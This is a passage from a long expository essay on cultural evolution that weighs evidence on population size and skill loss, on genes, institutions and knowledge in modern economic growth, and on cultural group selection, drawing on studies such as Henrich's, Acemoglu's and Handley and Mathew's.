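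The evidence about fishing has the same problem. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has suggested that they came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never fished. That may be true, but then they wouldn't have lost the skill, and the model's most striking prediction is about loss. If the bone points were also easy to make, Tasmania is poor evidence for that prediction.

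Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. They report that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents, and that larger populations are no more skilled in simulations where learners copy their parents or the most common behaviour. Learners who fall behind can also practise longer.

How much population matters also depends on what "complex" means. Henrich counts a skill as complex if it is hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which concerns how much the parts of a thing depend on each other, and found that population mattered much less.

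### Counting tools

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared fishing and shellfishing tools in ten island societies of Oceania. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more elaborate ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the relationship was loose, and Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that islands with more contact with other islands also tended to have richer toolkits.

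*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar link among small-scale farmers and herders in several parts of the world. But the link is hard to find among hunter-gatherers. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation. Only the two studies of food-producing societies supported population size as an explanation. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk. People have good reason to make specialised, elaborate equipment where a failed hunt can mean starvation. A later review, *Expanding the causal menu*, also finds that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population size does.

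Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defended their approach in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), a letter to the same journal. Kline and Boyd had already answered an earlier negative result by pointing out that headcounts don't measure contact between groups. In Henrich's model, N is the number of people who learn from one another, which can be many times the size of a small band that trades and marries widely. The sea makes N easier to estimate on islands, which may be why the effect appears there.

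The reply is reasonable, but the positive results face another objection. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time boatbuilder gets more practice than someone who builds a boat every few years. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither positive study allowed for this. Population size could therefore affect toolkits through specialisation rather than in the way Henrich proposed.

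### Experiments with groups

In a laboratory experiment, Maxime Derex and his colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they made a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net. In the larger groups, designs deteriorated less, players improved them more often, and the group was more likely to keep both tools in use.

Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues used a different design in their 2014 paper, *Sociality influences cultural complexity*. They kept the size of each "generation" the same and varied how many people each learner could study. Over ten generations, participants tried to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Performance improved over the generations when participants could study five predecessors, but not when they could study only one. In a second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie climbing knots.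 Skill declined over the generations in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one teacher.

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) report that the worst participant in the last generation of the well-connected group beat the best participant in the last generation of the less-connected group. The learners with five teachers concentrated on the best performers and combined parts of their work. Henrich told reporters that for producing complex tools "it's better to be social than smart", according to History News Network. The experiments varied how connected people were but not how clever they were, so they cannot show which matters more.

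An experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, flight distance improved over generations when participants could study one predecessor's plane, but not when they could study two or four. People who worked alone improved about as much as those with one plane to study. Studying more planes may have overloaded participants' memory and made it harder to choose what to copy.

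Henrich's equation can explain part of this. With N = 1, it predicts improvement whenever α is less than 0.577β, meaning that the skill is easy to copy or that learners often improve on it. Paper planes may be such a case, because anyone can fold one and see at once how far it flies. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that connection matters little when a task is simple or people can learn it well alone. But the equation never predicts that extra teachers will do harm, because it assumes that finding and copying the best one takes no time or effort.

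How much is lost in copying also depends on what learners can see. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* describes an experiment in which players who saw exactly how others had combined resources could easily make the same item, while those with partial information had to guess the missing steps. This difference strongly affected how much knowledge accumulated.

### Why partial connection can help

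In *Collective minds*, Derex and Boyd (2016) found that partly connected groups got further than fully connected ones. They asked groups of six to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels, with each level building on the last. In the fully connected groups, all six members worked together throughout. In the partly connected groups, they worked in three pairs, which exchanged members twice.

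When everyone can see everyone else's results, the first good solution spreads quickly and people stop developing alternatives. When people work in separate pairs, each pair can pursue a different approach long enough to find something useful, and a newcomer from another pair then brings an idea to combine with it. Henrich and Muthukrishna compare the loss of alternatives to the history of the car. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908, electric cars largely vanished from American roads for a century. The comparison is loose because electric cars also needed better batteries.

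How connected a group should be depends on the goal. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* describes a 2025 model in which adding links always raised the highest level of development a group reached, but reduced the number of different traits it invented. The average benefit to the group was greatest at an intermediate number of links. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports a similar trade-off in another model, where well-connected groups became more proficient but lost variety.

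Models also differ on how much a larger population helps. In the 2025 model, as in Henrich's, accumulation grows with the logarithm of population size, at least when everyone is connected. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, separate populations develop their own ideas and then combine them, and small increases in population can have disproportionately large effects. Doubling the number of ideas from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Most pairs are useless, and somebody has to try them, but the returns to size are still better if progress comes from combining ideas than from finding the best performer of a single skill.

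Henrich and Muthukrishna find support for combination in American patents. Between 1880 and 1940, people with the same surname patented more in counties with a greater variety of surnames, a rough measure of cultural and occupational diversity. Comparing people who share a surname helps to separate the effect of place from that of family background. Patents per person also doubled in the two decades after a railway reached a county. But a railway brings customers and money as well as ideas, so connecting people may explain only part of the increase.

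### How much individual reasoning contributes

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individuals more of the credit. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he writes that complex ideas arise because some person "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and makes something. He stresses what cultural evolution researchers call guided variation.

Muthukrishna and Henrich reply that invention depends heavily on luck, small improvements and the recombination of existing ideas. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally touched it to a hot stove. Several people often reach the same idea independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population.

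Such coincidences show that no particular genius was indispensable, but they do not show that reasoning was unimportant. Many people read Malthus, but very few arrived at natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich themselves say that Goodyear could make use of his accident because he already knew what was wrong with rubber.

Derex and other researchers tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it, in an experiment described in ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019). Participants adjusted weights on the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They worked in 14 chains of five, each person starting from what the previous one had passed on. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the last participants understood no better than the first what made a wheel fast.

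This is good evidence that people can improve a device whose workings they don't understand. But the wheel had only four weights to move, and every trial gave a clear result. Trial and error works much less well on a rocket engine, which has far more possible designs and is very expensive to test. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, which sides with Muthukrishna and Henrich, accepts that a partial understanding of causes can drive small improvements, but attributes large leaps mainly to luck and recombination.

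Henrich's model shows where the two sides differ. If people reasoned well enough, the typical learner would match or surpass the teacher, so α would be zero or negative and skill would grow in a population of any size. Henrich accepts that this can happen with simple skills. He argues that in most crafts people make the obvious improvements within a few generations, which leaves only changes that are hard to work out. Most learners then fall short of the best, and progress depends on the few who match or surpass them.

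The argument is plausible for bows and canoes but weaker for fields such as physics, where people can use theory to work out which changes are worth trying. Reasoning also affects β, since people who think about a problem will try things that nobody would do by accident. *Not by transmission alone* argues that research on cultural evolution has concentrated on how ideas spread and neglected how people invent them. More recently, in *Social Tinkering*, Chater and Christiansen (2025) traced the complexity of culture to the gradual build-up of improvised changes, which allows a role for both individual ingenuity and the group.

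Henrich hoped in 2004 that experimental archaeologists would measure α and β for real crafts. Without such measurements, it is hard to predict which skills a capable person can improve alone and which need a large community. Researchers can also too easily explain a failed experiment afterwards by saying the task was too simple.

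## Institutions, knowledge and biology in modern progress

Bows and canoes are difficult to use as evidence because nobody recorded how they improved. Records from the last three centuries are much better, and they cover the largest rise in human capability so far. If such rises come mainly from culture and institutions, and only slightly from genetic change, we should be able to see this in those records.

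### What rose, and by how much

Income, lifespan and child survival are fairly easy to compare across the period. Income is the crudest measure of the three, because cigarettes and vaccines both count toward it at their price. Almost everyone would agree that fewer children dying is an improvement.

According to Caprettini's *Nobel Prize in Economics* (2025), every society stagnated until about 1800. Growth sometimes began, but war, epidemics or natural disasters undid it within a few generations. Industrialised countries now normally grow by 1 to 2% a year, according to Briefly's *Economics Nobel prize won by researchers who showed how science boosts growth*. Over two centuries, growth of 1% a year makes income per person seven times as high, and growth of 2% makes it 52 times as high.

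Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023 (Our World in Data, *Life expectancy*, 2025). Even for the leading European countries, early estimates barely reach 40 (Roser, *Twice as long*, 2018). The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted by Econlib (2007), estimates that women in pre-industrial societies had five children on average, of whom two survived. In 2024 the worldwide death rate before the age of five was 37.4 per 1,000 births (World Health Organization, *Child mortality (under 5 years)*, 2026), so more than 96% of children survived. That rate has fallen by 60% since 1990, but the yearly decline has slowed from 3.9% between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5% since (UNICEF, *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts*, 2026).

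### The timing argument

Akbari and colleagues, who used ancient genomes to trace ten thousand years of selection, count 29 years to a generation. Three centuries are therefore about ten generations, and the rise in life expectancy since 1900 took four. At the rates they measured, the frequencies of gene variants change very little in that time. A variant that made up 10% of the copies of its gene in 1725 would make up 10.4% today under selection of median strength, and only 12% if it had spread as fast as the coeliac variant, one of the fastest they found.

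The genetic score that predicts intelligence test results rose by only about 0.02 standard deviations in three centuries. Even if one standard deviation of that score were worth 15 IQ points, which is a generous assumption, the gain would be about 0.3 points. That is too small to account for a sevenfold rise in income or a doubling of life expectancy.

This argument's weak point is its reliance on long-run average rates. Animal breeders can transform a herd in ten generations by letting only a few animals reproduce, so rapid genetic change in people is possible in principle. But it would require some people to have far more children than others, and parish registers and censuses would show that. The argument also concerns only what has changed since 1700; people needed capable brains to learn engineering, but they already had them by then.

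### Test scores and genes in the twentieth century

Average intelligence test scores rose steeply for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. A meta-analysis cited in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) puts the rise at 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade.

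The breeder's equation gives the strength of selection needed for genes to produce this rise. Forty-six years is 1.6 generations, so scores had to rise by 8.7 points per generation. If heritability were 0.5, parents would have had to score an average of 17 points above the population mean, as they would if only the top-scoring 30% of people had children, and no selection close to that strong occurred.

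In Iceland, selection even ran the other way, against genetic variants associated with more schooling. Kong and colleagues used a polygenic score for years of schooling, which adds up the variants a person carries and weights each by how strongly it is associated with schooling in large samples. The score used about 620,000 positions in the genome and explained 3.74% of the variation in schooling among Icelanders. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and those who became mothers did so seven months later. The effect on men was similar but weaker. The difference in number of children came almost entirely from early births. The score no longer predicts how many children people had if one leaves out those born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger.

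Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score seemed to fall by 0.018 standard deviations a decade. This overstated the fall because people with high scores tend to live longer, so the oldest people still alive to give a blood sample had higher scores on average than their generation as a whole. Kong and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated a fall of 0.010 standard deviations a decade.

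That corresponds to 0.038 IQ points a decade. Since the score captures only a fraction of the relevant genes, they extrapolated to the rest and got a decline of 0.30 points a decade, a tenth the size of the Flynn effect and in the opposite direction. (They couldn't measure the Flynn effect in Iceland.) Over three centuries the larger figure would add up to nine points, so genes could matter on this timescale. The extrapolation assumes that the variants they missed behave like the ones they measured, and it may well be too high, but a genetic decline of any size cannot explain a rise in test scores.

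The Flynn effect has since stalled or reversed in several rich countries. In Norway, the scores of young men tested for military service began to fall, starting with those born in the mid-1970s. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that both the earlier rise and the later fall appear between brothers. Brothers draw their genes from the same parents, so the causes must lie largely in how they grew up. Rising scores may also be a result of progress rather than a cause. Children do better on tests when they are well fed and stay at school longer, and good nutrition and longer schooling became common because countries grew richer.

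### What polygenic scores can show

A polygenic score can show that the mix of genetic variants in a population has shifted, and in which direction, but it is much weaker evidence about what people could do.

Each genetic variant has a tiny effect, which is hard to separate from everything that goes with it. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that the first large study of schooling, in 2013, covered about 125,000 people and found three variants, which explained about 0.02% of the differences in their schooling. Later studies with up to three million people found thousands of variants, but some of these predict schooling because of the homes children grow up in. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* tested this in 1,095 families. Children with a genetic score one standard deviation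 higher did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at 16, but this advantage shrank to 0.22 after adjustment for their parents' scores. Parents who carry these variants may read more to their children, and they tend to marry each other. Kong and colleagues' conversion into IQ points depends on why the score predicts schooling, though their count of births doesn't.

The same variants can also matter more in one school system than in another. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compared Britons born in 1946, 1958 and 1970. The share with degrees rose from 9% to 31% across these groups, and the score predicted schooling better in the later ones. *The Bell Curve Revisited* found no such increase in the United States. If the link between a score and schooling can change within 24 years in one country, the score is a poor guide to the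 abilities of Neolithic farmers or of English weavers in 1700.

Shifts in scores don't always come from selection either. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, several of 33 scores moved by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of British births. Emigration or differences in who volunteered for the study could have caused this. The direction of selection also varies. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* cites records from Estonia and the Nordic countries in which the link between schooling and number of children runs in opposite directions for men and women.

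### Clark's "survival of the richest"

The timing argument deals with genetic change after industry began, but Clark puts the decisive change earlier. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) he argues that population growth used to cancel any gain in income, so on average only two of a woman's children could survive. In England, from about 1250 to 1800, the rich left more surviving children than the poor. His evidence includes the wills of more than 3,000 people in the seventeenth century, according to UC Davis' *Economic historian explores the rise of modern civilization*. There were not enough high-status positions for all these children, so many moved down into humbler occupations and took their parents' thrift and diligence with them. Clark leaves open how much of this inheritance was genetic and how much was cultural.

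Economics from the Top Down's *A Review of Gregory Clark's "A Farewell to Alms"* (2019) accepts that the rich had more children, but objects that this was true in almost every society with a hierarchy. Something so common can't explain why industry began in England. Clark could answer that the rich out-reproduced the poor by more in England than elsewhere, but he would need evidence comparing England with other societies, and would still have to show that parents passed the relevant traits to their children.

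In *Survival of the Richest?*, Boberg-Fazlić used family histories reconstructed from English records to test Clark's account of how middle-class values spread. The middle classes did have more children than the classes below them, but far too few people moved from the middle to the lower classes to spread those values through the country as Clark supposes.

Ancient DNA also gives Clark's account little support. The variants that predict household income today shifted by 1.12 standard deviations in ten thousand years, the largest change among the three behavioural traits that Akbari and colleagues highlight. At that rate, they would shift by 0.06 standard deviations in the 550 years Clark's account covers. As with test scores, most of the change came long before 1250. But a study of all Europe and the Near East could miss a short burst of selection in England alone. If the inheritance was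 mostly cultural, Clark's account describes cultural evolution in which habits spread because the families that had them were larger.

He also argues against institutions as the explanation for industrialisation. As Darwinian Conservatism (2007) summarises it, medieval England already protected private property and had low taxes and free markets, yet industry came only centuries later. This is a good reason to think such institutions were not enough, but it doesn't show that England could have industrialised without them.

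### The colonial-origins study

Douglass North saw institutions as the main driver of modern progress because they determine whether people benefit from their effort. A farmer will drain his land if he expects to keep it, but not if he expects a lord or an official to take it. In North's account, secure property and limits on rulers therefore lead people to invest in equipment and education, and to use both more efficiently.

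Rich countries have more secure property. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson measured this in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), using an index of protection against expropriation that runs from 0 to 10. In 64 former colonies, each extra point was associated with about 68% more income per person. Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile 7.8, which would predict that Chile was about three times as rich, but it was more than eleven times as rich.

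But rich countries may be able to afford better courts, some third factor may produce both, and the experts who compile such an index may rate rich places too favourably when they are unsure. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago and affected income today only through them. They chose the death rate of early European settlers, and reasoned as follows.

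1. Where disease killed most newcomers, few Europeans settled.
2. Where few settled, colonial powers built states to extract wealth, with little protection for property and few checks on government. Where many settled, they demanded the rights they had at home.
3. These institutions outlasted independence.
4. They still affect income.

Historical evidence supports each of the first three steps. In 1792–93, 72% of the Sierra Leone Company's European settlers died in their first year. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, and the government sent them to Australia, where ex-convicts soon demanded jury trials and elections. In the Belgian Congo, taxes took nearly 60% of Africans' income in the 1920s and 1930s. Guatemala kept forced labour for its coffee estates until 1945, long after Spanish rule. New elites had little reason to pay for better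 institutions when they profited from the existing ones.

Settler deaths alone explained over a quarter of the variation in institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues then compared incomes using only the part of the institutional differences that settler deaths predict. The estimated effect of institutions on income grew. By this estimate, improving Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could raise its income as much as sevenfold in the long run. Once they allowed for institutions, being in Africa or near the equator did not make a country poorer.

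This argument assumes that settler deaths are linked to present-day income only through institutions. The most obvious objection is that the diseases that killed settlers could also lower income today. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever did little harm to most local adults, who had acquired immunity. Indian troops in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 11 to 13 per 1,000 a year, while British troops in the same colonies died at a rate of 70 to 170.

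Albouy (2012) criticised the data on settler deaths. For 36 of the 64 countries, Acemoglu and colleagues had used death rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. They had also mixed death rates for bishops, labourers and soldiers on campaign in a way that favoured their hypothesis. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between settler deaths and institutions was no longer reliable.

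Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, agreed that a few extremely high death rates could distort the result, but said that the result held when they capped those rates. In the 2012 version of the reply, they objected that Albouy had dropped all of Latin America and much of Africa, almost 60% of the sample, despite plentiful information on European deaths there. Auer (2007) tried to avoid the disputed records by predicting death rates from a geographic model of disease. This deals with errors in the records, but makes it harder to rule out a direct effect of climate and disease on income. The historical case for the chain is stronger than the sevenfold estimate, which relies on death rates that nobody can now remeasure.

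### Skills and useful knowledge

Settlers brought their laws with them, but they could also often read and knew trades. A study based on settler deaths therefore can't easily separate the effect of institutions from that of human capital (people's education and skills). *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) concludes that human capital is the more basic source of growth. On this account, poor countries escape poverty through good policies, often under dictators, and improve their political institutions afterwards.

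Who is right hardly matters for the claim that culture drives progress, since people learn both laws and literacy from others. It matters more for the claim about groups, because running a court takes several people, while one person can teach another to read.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, emphasises what people know. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, about why things work, and prescriptive knowledge, the instructions for making them work. Earlier societies had windmills and printing presses but not sustained growth. Mokyr thinks growth lasts when each kind of knowledge helps advance the other, which also requires a culture open to spreading and revising ideas, as Inside Story notes.

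Vaccination is a good example of this. Nobody in Jenner's time knew why his procedure worked, and doctors had no second human vaccine until the 1880s, when Louis Pasteur and others had begun to understand microbes. New vaccines then came quickly.

Knowledge also crosses borders more easily than institutions do. Life expectancy has more than doubled in every region of the world, according to Our World in Data, including regions with weak courts and predatory governments. A vaccine works the same way under any political system, but someone has to deliver it, and child deaths remain concentrated in some regions. The World Health Organization reports that sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia have less than 60% of the world's births but over 80% of deaths before the age of five. Knowledge explains more of the worldwide gain in health than institutions do, though institutions probably explain more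 of the gap in income.

### The two Koreas

Korea is strong evidence against explaining wealth by biology or ancient culture. Until 1945 it was one country, with one language and a long shared history. After the United States and the Soviet Union divided it, the North adopted central planning and collective ownership, while the South kept private property and markets. Although the North started with much of the heavy industry, within two generations the South was rich and the North was one of the poorest countries in Asia. The two populations can't have diverged enough genetically in that time to explain the gap, and the differences in climate are far too small.

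The comparison is much weaker evidence about which institutions made the difference. The South's rapid growth began in the 1960s under Park Chung-hee, a general who had taken power in a coup. NBER's *Democracy, Dictators, and Growth*, a summary of Glaeser and colleagues' work, attributes East Asia's postwar success to dictators who chose policies good for growth, rather than to institutions that constrained them. The Korean case is therefore evidence that markets and private property help growth, but it is little evidence that checks on rulers do.

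The comparison doesn't separate institutions from knowledge either. The South traded with the world's richest economies, sent students abroad and bought foreign technology, while the North shut most of this out. The two also had different allies, received different kinds of aid and spent very different shares of their income on their armies. With only two countries, nobody can isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

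## Selection between groups

North and South Korea lived under different rules, and South Korea became far richer. When rules affect how groups fare, a rule can spread because the groups that follow it grow, win wars, or attract newcomers and imitators. Researchers call this cultural group selection. If it has been important, differences in how groups fare have shaped culture, as well as learning between individuals. It might also explain why people follow customs that demand large personal sacrifices, such as going into battle beside strangers.

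### How a costly custom can spread

Imagine two villages of 100 people, each with an irrigation ditch that needs clearing. In the upper village 80 people help, and in the lower village 20 do. People with good harvests raise more children and attract more imitators. Suppose that when nobody clears the ditch, each villager passes their habits on to 10 people. If the whole village helps, that number rises by 5 for everyone, and if half the village helps, it rises by 2.5. Each helper reaches one fewer person because of the time spent digging.

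| People who take on the habits of | Upper village | Lower village |
|---|---|---|
| each helper | 13 | 10 |
| each shirker | 14 | 11 |

Shirkers do better than helpers in both villages, so the share of helpers falls from 80% to 78.8% in the upper village and from 20% to 18.5% in the lower one. But the upper village passes its habits on to 1,320 people and the lower village to 1,080, so the share of helpers across both villages rises from 50% to 51.7%.

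If the villages stayed apart, the rise would not last, because shirkers would keep gaining in each until hardly anybody helped in either. Selection between groups can sustain a costly custom only if something keeps the groups different.

### The two-level Price equation

Henrich and Boyd used the Price equation to separate selection from the reconstruction of ideas. It can also separate selection between groups from selection within them. If people pass their habits on unchanged, it becomes:

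w̄Δx̄ = Cov(wⱼ, xⱼ) + E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, xᵢⱼ)]

Here *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if person *i* in group *j* helps and 0 if not, and *wᵢⱼ* is the number of people who take on that person's habits. *xⱼ* and *wⱼ* are the averages for group *j*. The left side is the change in the overall share of helpers, multiplied by the average of *w*. The first term on the right is positive if groups with more helpers pass their habits on to more people. The second is negative if helpers pass their habits on to fewer people than non-helpers in the same group do, averaged over all the groups. In the villages the two terms are +0.36 and −0.16, which add up to 0.20. Dividing by the average *w* of 12 gives 0.017, the rise from 50% to 51.7%.

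The size of each term depends on how much people vary between groups and within them. Let *F* be the share of all the variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of people and 1 if everyone within a group is alike but the groups differ. Let *B* be the net gain to the average member when a group goes from no helpers to all helpers, and *c* the cost to each helper. The first term is then proportional to *BF* and the second to −*c*(1 − *F*), so the custom spreads if

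B / c > (1 − F) / F

In the villages, *B* is 4, *c* is 1 and *F* is 0.36, so the benefit is 4 times the cost, more than the 1.8 times required. If 55 people helped in one village and 45 in the other, *F* would be 0.01, and the benefit would have to be 99 times the cost. When *F* is near zero, small changes in how much the groups differ therefore greatly change the benefit required.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, estimated *F* for neighbouring populations. They used the World Values Survey, an international poll of attitudes, for cultural differences and an earlier survey of human genes for genetic ones. On average *F* was about 0.08 for culture and 0.005 for genes. For a cultural trait to spread, the net benefit to the group would therefore have to be more than 11.5 times the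 individual cost, compared with more than 199 times for a genetic trait.

The estimate makes group selection much more plausible for culture than for genes, though it is still demanding to require that the group gain twelve times what the individual loses. The estimate also averages over many survey answers, and customs differ. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, calculated *F* for political, religious, ethnic and other groups, and found values from just over 0.01 to above 0.6. At 0.6, a custom can spread even if the group gains somewhat less than the individual loses.

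The condition also assumes that costs and benefits stay the same however many people join in. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) shows that when people gain by doing different things, or by all doing the same thing, a higher *F* can slow the spread of practices that are good for the group. For example, whale hunters at Lamalera in Indonesia need a harpooner, a helmsman and a bailer, as well as a carpenter and a blacksmith ashore. If harpooners all lived in one village and helmsmen in another, *F* would be high, but neither village could crew a boat. A large cultural difference between groups is therefore not enough to predict cooperation.

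### How groups stay different

Migration quickly evens out genetic differences between groups, because migrants bring their genes with them and pass them on. But migrants can adopt the customs of their new home, so cultural differences can persist. People tend to copy whatever is common around them and often punish those who behave differently, which gives migrants a reason to conform. They also prefer to learn from people who share their dialect or dress, which makes newcomers less influential.

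Institutions are especially hard to borrow. An outsider sees only part of how a foreign court or irrigation system works, and one person can't try it out alone because many people have to follow the new rules at once. Richerson and colleagues think this is one reason neighbouring societies can keep different institutions for a long time.

Punishment also makes helping less of a sacrifice. If the villagers fined every shirker as much as that person gained by skipping a day's digging, helpers would no longer be worse off than shirkers. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, raid their neighbours for cattle in parties that average 315 men. Many of the men are strangers to each other, and no chief orders them to go. Those who show cowardice risk a beating and a fine from others of their age group.

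People can use punishment to enforce almost any rule. In a 2008 experiment in 16 societies, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter let players punish each other in a game where everyone could contribute to a common fund. In some societies, players punished those who gave little, and contributions were high. In others, they also punished those who gave a lot, and contributions stayed low. Punishment keeps such groups different from each other, but doesn't make them all cooperative. For cooperative rules to spread, the groups that have them must also do better than other groups.

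They can do so in three ways, according to Richerson and colleagues. A group can outgrow or outlast its rivals, as some Protestant churches did in the twentieth-century United States through higher birth rates. People can imitate successful groups, as states have often done with the armies of stronger neighbours. People can also move between groups. In one experiment, players readily left a group that couldn't punish free-riders to join one that could. Imitation and migration allow a custom to spread without anyone dying or any group disappearing.

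### Evidence from New Guinea, Kenya and the history of states

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) tried to measure how fast group selection works when groups replace each other. They drew on ethnographers' records of fighting between small societies in New Guinea, where a defeated group often broke up and its survivors joined others. They used the rate at which groups disappeared to estimate that a custom helpful to its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of a region's groups.

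That is fast compared with genetic evolution, but much too slow to explain how practices such as vaccination spread across a continent in a few years. The estimate leaves out imitation and voluntary migration, which could make group selection faster. It also shows how quickly a helpful custom could spread at the observed rate of extinctions, but not that any particular custom spread this way.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, looked for evidence of past competition between groups. Where groups differ a lot in culture, this competition should favour customs that help insiders over outsiders. People should therefore be most willing to cooperate with strangers from culturally similar groups.

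They tested this among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana of Kenya, who herd animals and compete for pasture and water. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about how people should behave, and used the answers to calculate *F*. They also told people 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing an animal. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group, and people judged whether the main character had acted rightly.

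Differences between ethnic groups were much larger than differences within them:

| Comparison | F | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, neighbouring populations (Bell and colleagues) | 0.005 | 199 |
| Culture, neighbouring countries (Bell and colleagues) | 0.08 | 11.5 |
| Norms, within Kenyan ethnic groups (Handley and Mathew) | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Norms, between Kenyan ethnic groups (Handley and Mathew) | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |

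People were also less willing to cooperate across larger cultural differences. When *F* rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that someone would approve of cooperating fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect, which fits the theory, because raids decide who gets the cattle and the best grazing.

The main difficulty is separating the effects of distance and culture, because groups that live further apart also differ more in culture. The correlation between distance and *F* was 0.93. Handley and Mathew found that distance had no significant effect once they controlled for *F*. They also point out that raiding norms, the strongest predictor of cooperation, were the least correlated with distance (0.63).

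Another weakness is how they assigned values of *F*. Apart from some Rendille, they gave everyone who heard about a stranger from another ethnic group the same value, the average for all six pairs of ethnic groups. The result therefore depends largely on the contrast between people's own ethnic group and all the others. Other theories also predict that contrast, such as the theory that people find it easier to cooperate with those who follow the same rules.

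Handley and Mathew's best argument against these rivals is that raiding persists despite being so deadly. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. If people simply designed rules that benefited them, they should have agreed to stop raiding their neighbours. Elders do sometimes try to negotiate peace, but Turkana norms still encourage raids on other ethnic groups while discouraging theft from nearly a million fellow Turkana. Theories based on self-interest have trouble explaining this, but peace can also fail simply because neither side can punish the other's raiders.

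The Rendille are an exception. They were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with other Rendille clans, although the other clans are culturally closer to them. The Rendille are few and depend on the friendship of the stronger Samburu, and Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out this policy by discussion. So at least one norm in the study probably came from deliberate choice.

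Peter Turchin and his colleagues (2013) tested the theory on the history of large states. They simulated Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE as a grid of farming communities that could conquer each other. Institutions that held large societies together were a burden to maintain but helped societies win wars, and the losers tended to adopt them. War became more intense as military technologies such as chariots and cavalry spread, and was less intense in rugged country. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, but only 16% when the spread of military technology was left out.

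This is good evidence that war and horses contributed a lot to the rise of large states, but weaker evidence about the customs inside them. The historical data include where large states were but not which costly institutions their people followed, and a ruler with enough cavalry could also build an empire by force.

### Objections from Pinker and West

Pinker argued against group selection in a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*. He thinks the term "natural selection" properly applies to things that copy themselves many times with random errors, as genes do. Groups rarely do this, and people often change their customs on purpose. A conquering empire grows, but it doesn't produce offspring that inherit its traits. He also argues that armies have often relied on conscripts, slaves and paid soldiers, so a society's success in war doesn't show that its members evolved to sacrifice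 themselves.

Richerson and colleagues answer the point about copying with evidence of cultural descent. Related languages form family trees, and features of social organisation often follow the same trees. A study of Austronesian-speaking societies, which are spread across the Pacific and Southeast Asia, found that political complexity mostly rose and fell in small steps. If people freely redesigned their societies, the changes should be larger and family resemblances should fade. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern shows only that culture evolves by descent, since it would also appear if groups had never competed.

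Institutions can spread through competition between groups even if soldiers aren't self-sacrificing. Conscription and military pay are themselves institutions, and a society that has them may defeat one that doesn't. Pinker is right that we can learn little about human generosity from this.

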